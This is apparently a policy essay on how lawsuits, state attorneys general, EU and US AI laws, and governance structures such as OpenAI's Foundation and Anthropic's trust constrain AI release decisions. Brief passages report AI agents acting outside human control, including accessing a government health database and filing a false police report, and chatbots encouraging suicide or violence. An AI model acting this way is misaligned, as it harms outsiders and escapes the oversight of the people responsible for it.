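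The companies added safeguards soon after the first suits, when millions of people were already using their products. OpenAI announced improvements on the day the Raines sued, introduced parental controls the following month, and later began estimating users' ages. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations about a year after Garcia sued. The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but they also brought bad publicity, and lawmakers were acting at the same time. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that California passed a law in October 2025 requiring chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content.

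### Claims by people who never used the product

Outsiders have an even harder time in court. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. If courts accept this defence, they will create a bad incentive for developers to read fewer conversations, since doing so would make it easier to say that they did not know.

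Defamation law may be more useful to outsiders, because a false statement harms the person it describes, no matter who prompted the AI. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements its AI had made, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

It is not yet clear who must pay when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer. According to Techdirt, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 that the main American hacking law treats a person, not the agent, as the one who gains access to a computer. The agent's developer, the business that offered it and the customer who gave it a task could each blame the others.

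In November four advocacy groups tried to avoid the problem of measuring damages by seeking court orders instead of money. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of letting models act outside human control. Besides the Hugging Face incident, it mentions unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the groups won, a judge could require precautions whatever the value of L, though the judge would have less technical help than a specialised regulator.

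### The attorneys general

State attorneys general can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of 42 opened an investigation of OpenAI in June 2026, just after the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation of $852 billion. New York's attorney general demanded documents on advertising, health data, minors and older people. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the demand also covered sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged. OpenAI's revenue and its users' welfare are most likely to conflict on these subjects.

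OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" to a multistate investigation into possible harm to users. In ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026), it pointed to its age prediction, parental tools and ban on advertising that targets children. The investigation may have given OpenAI another reason to postpone its listing, although Altman's public explanation was about safety in general.

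Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman that month. *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026) describes the suit as a likely model for other plaintiffs, whether or not it succeeds. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, especially to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

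These suits largely avoid the question of what caused a particular death, because a state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers has to show that the company's claims were misleading. Arizona's consumer fraud law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so 100,000 violations could cost a company $1 billion, though a court might count far fewer. Developers might respond by making their products safer or by making more modest claims about them.

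### The rules in force and their penalties

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. Developers must document each model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 and can order them to withdraw a model.

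California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident.

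The table compares the maximum penalties with Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion, based on the third quarter of 2026.

| Rule | Decision it can change | Maximum penalty | For a company with $68 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Releasing a large model in the EU before testing it and reducing its risks | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $2.0 billion, or 11 days' revenue |
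| EU AI Act, banned uses | Offering a "nudification" app, which makes fake nude images of real people | 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher | $4.8 billion, or 26 days' revenue |
| California's SB-53 | Releasing a model in breach of the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes' revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Releasing a model without the required framework, or hiding an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 8 to 23 minutes' revenue |
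| California's chatbot law | Offering a companion chatbot without a suicide protocol | $1,000 per violation or the user's actual loss, whichever is higher | No fixed limit |

In the launch example, a 1% chance of the $2.0 billion EU fine would cost the developer an expected $20 million, more than the $14.6 million it gains by launching at L = 0.2. A $1 million fine under California's SB-53, even if it were certain, would take away only 7% of that gain. The law probably has more influence through the information it produces, which employees, journalists and shareholders' lawyers can use.

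An early dispute showed that compliance can depend on how a framework is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB-53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The EU's rules for high-risk uses mainly concern adopters. An insurer that used AI to price health cover or choose whom to hire would, for instance, have to have people oversee the system. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Until December 2027, the insurer can adopt such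 a system without meeting these duties, although discrimination and privacy laws still apply.

### Proposals before Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

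- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the government block a dangerous model, but it would not set binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models did unintended harm to third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

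Another proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability law to AI systems, which would settle whether a chatbot is a product. Bloomberg Government reports that Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025. The bill would make it easier for users to sue, but the SAFE AI Act would do more for third parties, who bear most of the harm that companies don't currently account for.

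### Products that reached Europe late

The best evidence that regulation changes release decisions comes from products that companies have delayed or withheld in Europe. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Google launched its Bard chatbot in Britain that March but didn't offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's regulator had asked for more information and Google had given users more control over their data.

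In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from the EU that year because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to work with competitors' products. Apple argued that this could make users' data less secure. European Mac owners got the features in October 2024, and iPhone and iPad owners got them the following spring. The Digital Markets Act covered Apple's systems for phones and tablets but not for Macs, so the law probably caused the delay. Apple's security argument is harder to judge, because the company also makes money by keeping rivals out, and a public delay puts pressure on regulators.

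Meta withheld some of its more advanced Llama models from the EU in July 2024, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its main concern was whether privacy law allowed it to train models on Europeans' posts. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, whose privacy law was almost identical. The British plan supports Meta's complaint about how EU regulators were applying the rules, but it also means the text of the law did not rule out a release.

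These delays are weak evidence about the effect of the AI Act, because its duties for models had not yet begun. The laws behind the delays carry larger maximum fines, 4% of worldwide revenue for privacy violations and 10% under the Digital Markets Act. Those laws also protect privacy and competition more than they guard against dangerous capabilities. The delays therefore show that the threat of large fines can postpone a launch, but not that postponing it made AI safer.

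The social network X is a clearer example of a law reducing harm. In January 2026, after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others without their consent, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it. X then said it would stop Grok from producing images of real people in revealing clothes wherever such images were illegal. X could evidently have done this earlier, and it protected people less in places without such laws.

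### Lobbying and the risk of retaliation

Companies also try to change rules before they have to comply with them. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine by 90%. In Europe, the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. They got a 16-month delay for most high-risk uses.

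*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) argues that even Anthropic supports only the safety laws it likes. The company opposed California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the weaker SB 53. But after legislators made many of the amendments Anthropic had requested, Amodei wrote that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs. One of the company's requests was for less enforcement before harm occurred and more reliance on liability afterwards. That would have left developers freer to decide when to launch, but it would have protected outsiders only as far as victims could prove their claims and developers could pay.

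The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes another attempt to shape the law, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Companies and their leaders have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter rules, and Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

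The federal government has opposed state regulation too. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. A developer that expects a court to strike down a state's law has less reason to spend money complying with it.

The US government can also stop a release without a new safety law. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration told Anthropic to shut off two of its models to users abroad, citing national security. David Linthicum, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), expected a quick settlement followed by similar disputes, and warned of a "chilling effect" in which OpenAI might also hesitate before releasing a model. Such orders can make developers cautious, but companies can plan much more easily for a published standard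 than for a sudden order.

Anthropic has told investors that supporting regulation may be expensive. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company fears investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. The prospectus lists the Pentagon dispute, the possible return of export controls and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. It does not name Trump, who had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". Companies have to list such risks, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely retaliation is. Anthropic said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy, but a smaller developer that depended on federal contracts might decide not to.

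## Company structures meant to protect a public mission

Laws and lawsuits leave most release decisions to a developer's directors, who normally depend on investors for their seats. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to weaken that dependence. Each raises money from investors who expect a return, but lets a separate body appoint directors who can put the company's mission ahead of that return. Investors do not choose the people with this power, whom Fried and Reiter of Harvard Law School call "mission guardians".

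### Who can give up investors' money

In the launch example at L = 0.2, waiting three months costs the company $14.6 million and spares other people $21.6 million of expected harm. Directors elected by investors will probably launch, because they could lose their seats for giving up the money, but a guardian could choose to wait.

A guardian's freedom to choose depends on who can dismiss the guardian. If investors have that power, the guardian will insist on delays only as often as they tolerate them. Giving nobody that power removes this limit, but it also leaves the guardian free to make expensive mistakes, such as insisting on a delay when an accident is too unlikely to justify it.

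To restrain a company, the guardians of its mission need more than the right to appoint directors. They must also hear about a launch in time to act, and they need employees who will carry out their decision and enough money to keep the company running. Employees and investors provide most of what the guardians need, so they can resist them even without a vote to remove them.

### OpenAI as a nonprofit with investors

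OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners and cannot distribute profits. Its directors chose their own successors. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. OpenAI capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

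A cap on returns makes investors less willing to back long shots. Suppose someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and had to choose between a strategy certain to bring them $500 million and one with a 10% chance of $10 billion and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth $1 billion on average without the cap but only $100 million with it, so the cap makes the certain $500 million more attractive. But the cap makes no difference to investors who are still far below it, so they would want the extra $14.6 million from an early launch as much as any other shareholder would.

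The board also lacked some of the information it needed to use its legal powers. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said that the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, which would have left it no chance to veto the release.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

A year later the board used its greatest power, and lost most of its members within days.

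1. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not need investors' consent.
2. Investors pressed the board to take him back. They had no votes with which to replace the directors, but Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him.
3. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, many of whom owned shares in the company, threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fried and Reiter.
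4. Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to Altman's return. All but one of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors could legally have refused to give way, but they would then have controlled a company with about 70 employees and little prospect of raising more money. With the employees' help, investors therefore had leverage over the board even though they could not vote it out.

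It is not clear that the directors were trying to protect the public from dangerous AI. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. Fried and Reiter write that safety was apparently part of the reason. Both could be true, because directors who distrust what a chief executive tells them cannot judge whether his products are safe.

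### What the attorneys general secured in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI said it needed more money than it could raise under the cap, because investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares. It proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. But a nonprofit must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general can sue to enforce this. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

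The restructuring of October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of them. It also has these powers, which Stokel-Walker and Fried and Reiter describe:

- The Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company, and it can veto major transactions.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must disregard investors' interests entirely.
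- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can require changes to safety procedures. It can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

The committee's power fills a gap in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which leaves the decision to the chief executive unless the board reverses it. In the launch example, the committee could order the three-month wait without giving any weight to the $14.6 million.

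Whether it would do so depends on the people involved. Fried and Reiter found that the Foundation had appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board, so almost the same people were responsible for the company's growth and for deciding when to restrain it. The Foundation's shares also give it a reason to want higher profits, even though it would spend the money on charitable work. Its 26% share of the extra $14.6 million would be worth about $3.8 million.

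Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she said of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also pointed out that companies have to disclose so little that outsiders struggle to judge their governance.

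Two Foundation directors now have no vote on the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The other is Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led OpenAI's alignment work and joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as an observer, so he is much better placed to hear of a planned launch than Toner was in 2022. Neither he nor Kolter has a career at OpenAI to protect, but the directors who serve on both boards still outnumber them.

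These terms could also change. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure prevented OpenAI from listing at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI has postponed its listing, which removes that pressure for now.

### Musk's attempt to enforce the original mission

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued to enforce its original purpose. He accused OpenAI and its leaders of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. Musk also ran a competing developer, so he would have gained commercially if the court had undone the restructuring.

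In May 2026 a federal jury in California found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict left the restructuring in place without settling whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It also suggests that donors are unreliable enforcers, because they have to sue before the legal deadline even if the change in a charity's purpose takes years to become obvious. In practice, the attorneys general remain the main outside check on the Foundation.

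### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic began as a public benefit corporation with ordinary investors and later created its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits but lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors under the terms in force after the November listing. Under those terms, trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on reappointment and choose new trustees by majority vote.

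*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They influence releases mainly through the directors they choose, two of whom made up the board's safety and risk committee in October. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. Anthropic's safety policy does require the trust's approval in some cases where a model adds to a risk that already exists. But Anthropic has rewritten that policy before, so this power is less secure than the trust's right to elect directors.

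Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring managers to leave the release of a dangerous model to the board. But Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing does establish who can pause a release, and wants investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. On either reading, a trustee who opposed a launch would usually have to persuade directors, who would then have to overrule managers.

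The trust's majority has also been less secure than it sounds. The trust gained it on 14 April 2026 with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. By October one of the trust's four seats was empty, which left three directors on each side. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, points out that the charter then let the chief executive break ties. Amodei, as chief executive, would therefore have won any disagreement between the two sides that month.

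Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its membership in October supports this view. The trustees were Neil Shah, who works in global health, the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. People with such backgrounds may be good at choosing directors and resisting pressure, but they would need advice to judge whether particular safeguards were adequate. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped select the original trustees.

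### The founders' vote and the employees' vote

Anthropic's seven founders control most of what the trust does not. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company that the founders own, with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors. The Class F share, like the trust's share, carries no right to profits. Holders of ordinary Class A shares, including people who bought them on the stock market, have the remaining 49.9% of the votes. The founders could therefore outvote all of them, and Anthropic can sell more shares without reducing the founders' percentage of the votes.

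The founders must agree among themselves to use this power. If a majority of those still at the company cannot agree, their votes are generally split in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes. Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has disappeared, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of the board each year.

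The largest outside investors have even less say than the public. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, and both held Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters. But Google and other investors also supply Anthropic with computing power or chips. Zinner reports that their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to influence a release. However, if Anthropic ran short of cash, a supplier could put more pressure on it through these contracts than most shareholders could through their votes.

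Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes on a few specified matters. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says the most important matter concerns one of the trust's four board seats. The trust must submit its choice for that seat to the board's nominating committee. If the committee refuses to approve the choice, it can send the decision to a vote of employees. The same procedure applies if the trust wants to remove that director without accusing them of misconduct.

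This seat decides the majority because the trust otherwise has three directors, the same number the founders elect. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder elects most of the board, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust has that power. A founder can therefore help block the trust's choice for the deciding seat, although employees would have the final word. Most employees also own shares, so it is hard to predict whether they would favor the mission or a higher share price.

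### Who can end the trust

A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders has always been able to amend the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains the original terms and calls the arrangement "a kind of modest experiment". The trustees and shareholders could amend the trust together. Until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, they could also amend it with the directors' consent. The shareholders' power to amend it without the trustees was a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions. The majority required would grow over time, because the designers expected commitment to the mission to matter more as the technology became more powerful.

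Fried and Reiter call this failsafe a "kill switch". They noted before the listing that Anthropic had not published the failsafe's full details. loops found no kill switch in the charter that applied in early October, and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was also unpublished.

The listing made it much harder for outside investors to use a switch of this kind. They have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot form even a simple majority without the founders. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. The people best placed to overrule the trust are therefore the managers it is supposed to supervise, together with their staff. This protects the trust from a revolt by investors, but not from a crisis like OpenAI's, in which almost all the staff sided with the chief executive.

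### Alphabet under its founders

Alphabet, which owns Google and Google DeepMind, is an ordinary corporation with no separate body to protect a public mission. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about 51% of the votes, so they could accept lower profits for as long as they liked. The table compares the three companies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The Foundation elects all of them | The trust elects four of seven and the founders, in effect, elect three | Shareholders, but Page and Brin can outvote the rest |
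| Who replaces those people | The Foundation's directors choose their successors | Trustees choose their successors, and the founders keep their vote until most have left | Nobody, while Page and Brin keep enough shares |
| What directors must consider | Only the mission on safety and security, and a balance of interests otherwise | A balance of investors' interests, affected people's interests and the mission | The interests of the company and its shareholders |
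| Who could end the arrangement | OpenAI, with the attorneys general's agreement | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Page and Brin, by selling their shares |

Page and Brin's voting control of Alphabet protects a mission only if they want it to, and nothing obliges them to explain what that mission is. Unlike trustees, they also lose money personally when profits fall. But they know the business well, and employees cannot easily defeat them by threatening to leave for an investor, as OpenAI's staff did. Anthropic combines founder control with trustees. Its founders have similar voting control over three board seats, and trustees who have nothing to gain financially fill the others.

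### Fried and Reiter's argument against guardians

According to Fried and Reiter, a company must hold three beliefs before it appoints guardians: that it should serve society as well as its investors, that directors chosen by investors cannot be trusted to do this, and that guardians can represent society instead. They dispute the last belief, describing guardians as "agents without principals". A lawyer has a client and a director has shareholders, but nobody in particular can tell a guardian what society wants or dismiss one who gets it wrong.

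1. Benefiting society is an open-ended goal. A company can tie a manager's pay to profit, but it cannot write a similar contract for guardians.
2. Investors cannot remove the guardians, so the guardians do not have to listen to them either.
3. Guardians with no incentive to resist may give in to investors, founders and employees who want more profit. They then do too little, which is the usual criticism of such structures.
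4. Guardians with nobody to restrain them may also do too much. They can damage the company so badly that they set back their own mission. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble".
5. A kill switch makes such damage less likely, because guardians know that investors can remove them. But it also makes them more likely to do too little.

Fried and Reiter argue that even good guardians may achieve little if only one or two developers have them, because rivals without guardians will take the opportunities those companies give up. A developer that waits alone faces the same problem.

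The argument that guardians lack accountability is convincing, but it does not show that they are as likely to go too far as to do too little. Investors, founders and staff press guardians towards profit every day, whereas a guardian goes too far only through bad judgment or excessive zeal. Fried and Reiter therefore rely heavily on real cases, and they have found only three companies with such guardians (Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic).

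### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave it with an independent board. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and Unilever filled the other two seats. The board was responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

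The board and Unilever managed their disagreements in private for about twenty years. The board says that in 2008 it objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, because of the damage to the local economy, and that Unilever kept the factory open. If that account is right, the board served the structure's purpose by changing a business decision for the benefit of people other than shareholders.

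In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Its independent directors wanted to end sales in Israeli-controlled territories beyond the country's 1967 borders. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law barred the licensee from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in those territories. At least six American states told their pension funds to sell the securities of Unilever, Ben & Jerry's parent company. One was New York, whose fund held shares worth $111 million. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in both places, which left the directors with no power over the sales.

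Fried and Reiter count this as double trouble because Unilever's shareholders also lost almost $10 billion in a short period. Most of that loss may have been unrelated to ice cream. Unilever had just published disappointing results, and one of the articles Fried and Reiter cite blames rising commodity prices. Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement, but the article they cite for that has a headline about a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor.

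The guardians still won some concessions. To settle a lawsuit, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, and it later agreed to spend $2 million a year on almonds from Palestinian farmers. Those terms led to further disputes, and in 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new company.

Too much power is also a doubtful explanation for the directors' failure. They could announce that sales would end, but Unilever controlled the business and could transfer it to someone else. If the directors had been able to choose the chief executive, as OpenAI's could, they might have achieved their aim, although at a higher cost to Unilever. The episode is better evidence that dividing power badly leads to conflict than that guardians with full control will undermine their own aims.

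Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers, but not which dispute it was or which side hired him. This is a reason to check the paper's account of events against other sources, but not to dismiss its reasoning.

### How well OpenAI fits the argument

Fried and Reiter's second example is the attempt to dismiss Altman. It nearly wiped out investors, and the researchers who reportedly cared most about safety, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

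The danger to investors was real but brief, and OpenAI's valuation rose to $80 billion within three months. Harm to the mission is harder to establish, because nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been if the board had left Altman in place. Some of those researchers might have left anyway, as Anthropic's founders had in 2021. If the independent review was right that the dispute was about trust, it is also a poor example of a board taking safety too far.

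The 2023 episode at OpenAI supports the usual criticism of guardians at least as strongly. The directors had very strong legal protection from investors, yet they gave way in four days. Future guardians who remember how the board overreached and then gave way may hesitate to act even when they should. A kill switch would not help, because OpenAI's investors and staff got their way without one.

Fried and Reiter's definition also leaves out many mission-led companies. The engineering company Bosch and the clothing company Patagonia have controlling owners with a mission but no investors seeking a return. Hershey and Novo Nordisk do have such investors, but Fried and Reiter consider their controlling bodies' missions too close to investors' interests to cause a severe conflict. These exclusions make sense for studying that conflict, but because of them, two troubled companies out of three don't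 show how often guardians fail in general.

### Whether money wins anyway

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) makes the opposite criticism. Lévesque compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether their different legal forms affect what they do, and concludes that all three follow the market in the end, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". Training and running AI costs so much that each company must keep investors interested, regardless of its charter.

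OpenAI's history fits Lévesque's claim. The company started without investors, then took them on with capped returns, and removed the cap when it needed more money. But "any tensions" is too strong. Anthropic gave up government work when it refused the Pentagon's terms and sales when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, though it could afford both decisions. It would be easier to defend the claim that companies accept losses for their mission only when those losses do not threaten their ability to raise money.

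Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law on public benefit corporations permits directors to balance the public's interests against shareholders', but does not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to strike that balance. The company created the trust to provide that accountability and incentive when its decisions would have consequences "far beyond Anthropic". The trust can reappoint directors who protect outsiders, a reward that other shareholders have little reason to offer. But the trustees are not accountable to the public either, as Fried and Reiter would point out.

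Anthropic justifies the founders' vote differently, describing them in its filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of the present founders, who left OpenAI partly over how it was developing AI. Investors and the public still have to trust seven people, most of whose wealth depends on the company they are supposed to restrain. OpenAI argues that a mission on this scale needs enormous amounts of money, and that the Foundation will have more to spend on public benefits if the company does well. Both claims are reasonable, but the second gives the Foundation a reason to favour growth, and its safety committee is most likely to have to object when the company is growing.

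### Release decisions that the structures may have changed

There is no well-documented case of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee stopping a release, though either may have done so. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that his committee at OpenAI could ask for a release to wait until the company had added safeguards, but he would not say whether it had used that power, because its proceedings were confidential. A committee can also influence a release without voting on it, if managers improve the safeguards because they expect it to object. Outsiders could see this only if OpenAI published the committee's requests.

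Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all faced the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of AI within a few months, so their responses can be compared. Anthropic refused, OpenAI reached an agreement within hours, and Google signed in April. If mission guardians had determined the answer, OpenAI should have behaved more like Anthropic than like Google. The comparison is rough, however, because OpenAI said its contract kept the limits Anthropic wanted, and Google decided after the government had already punished Anthropic for refusing.

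Anthropic's refusal is the most likely case of a company's structure affecting how it let customers use its models. Amodei and his colleagues handled the dispute, and nothing published suggests that the trust told them what to do. But the trust's power to elect directors could have helped them, because investors who disliked the decision had no way to replace the board. However, only one of the six investors interviewed at the time is known to have disagreed with Anthropic's position, so investors might not have replaced an ordinary board over the same decision.
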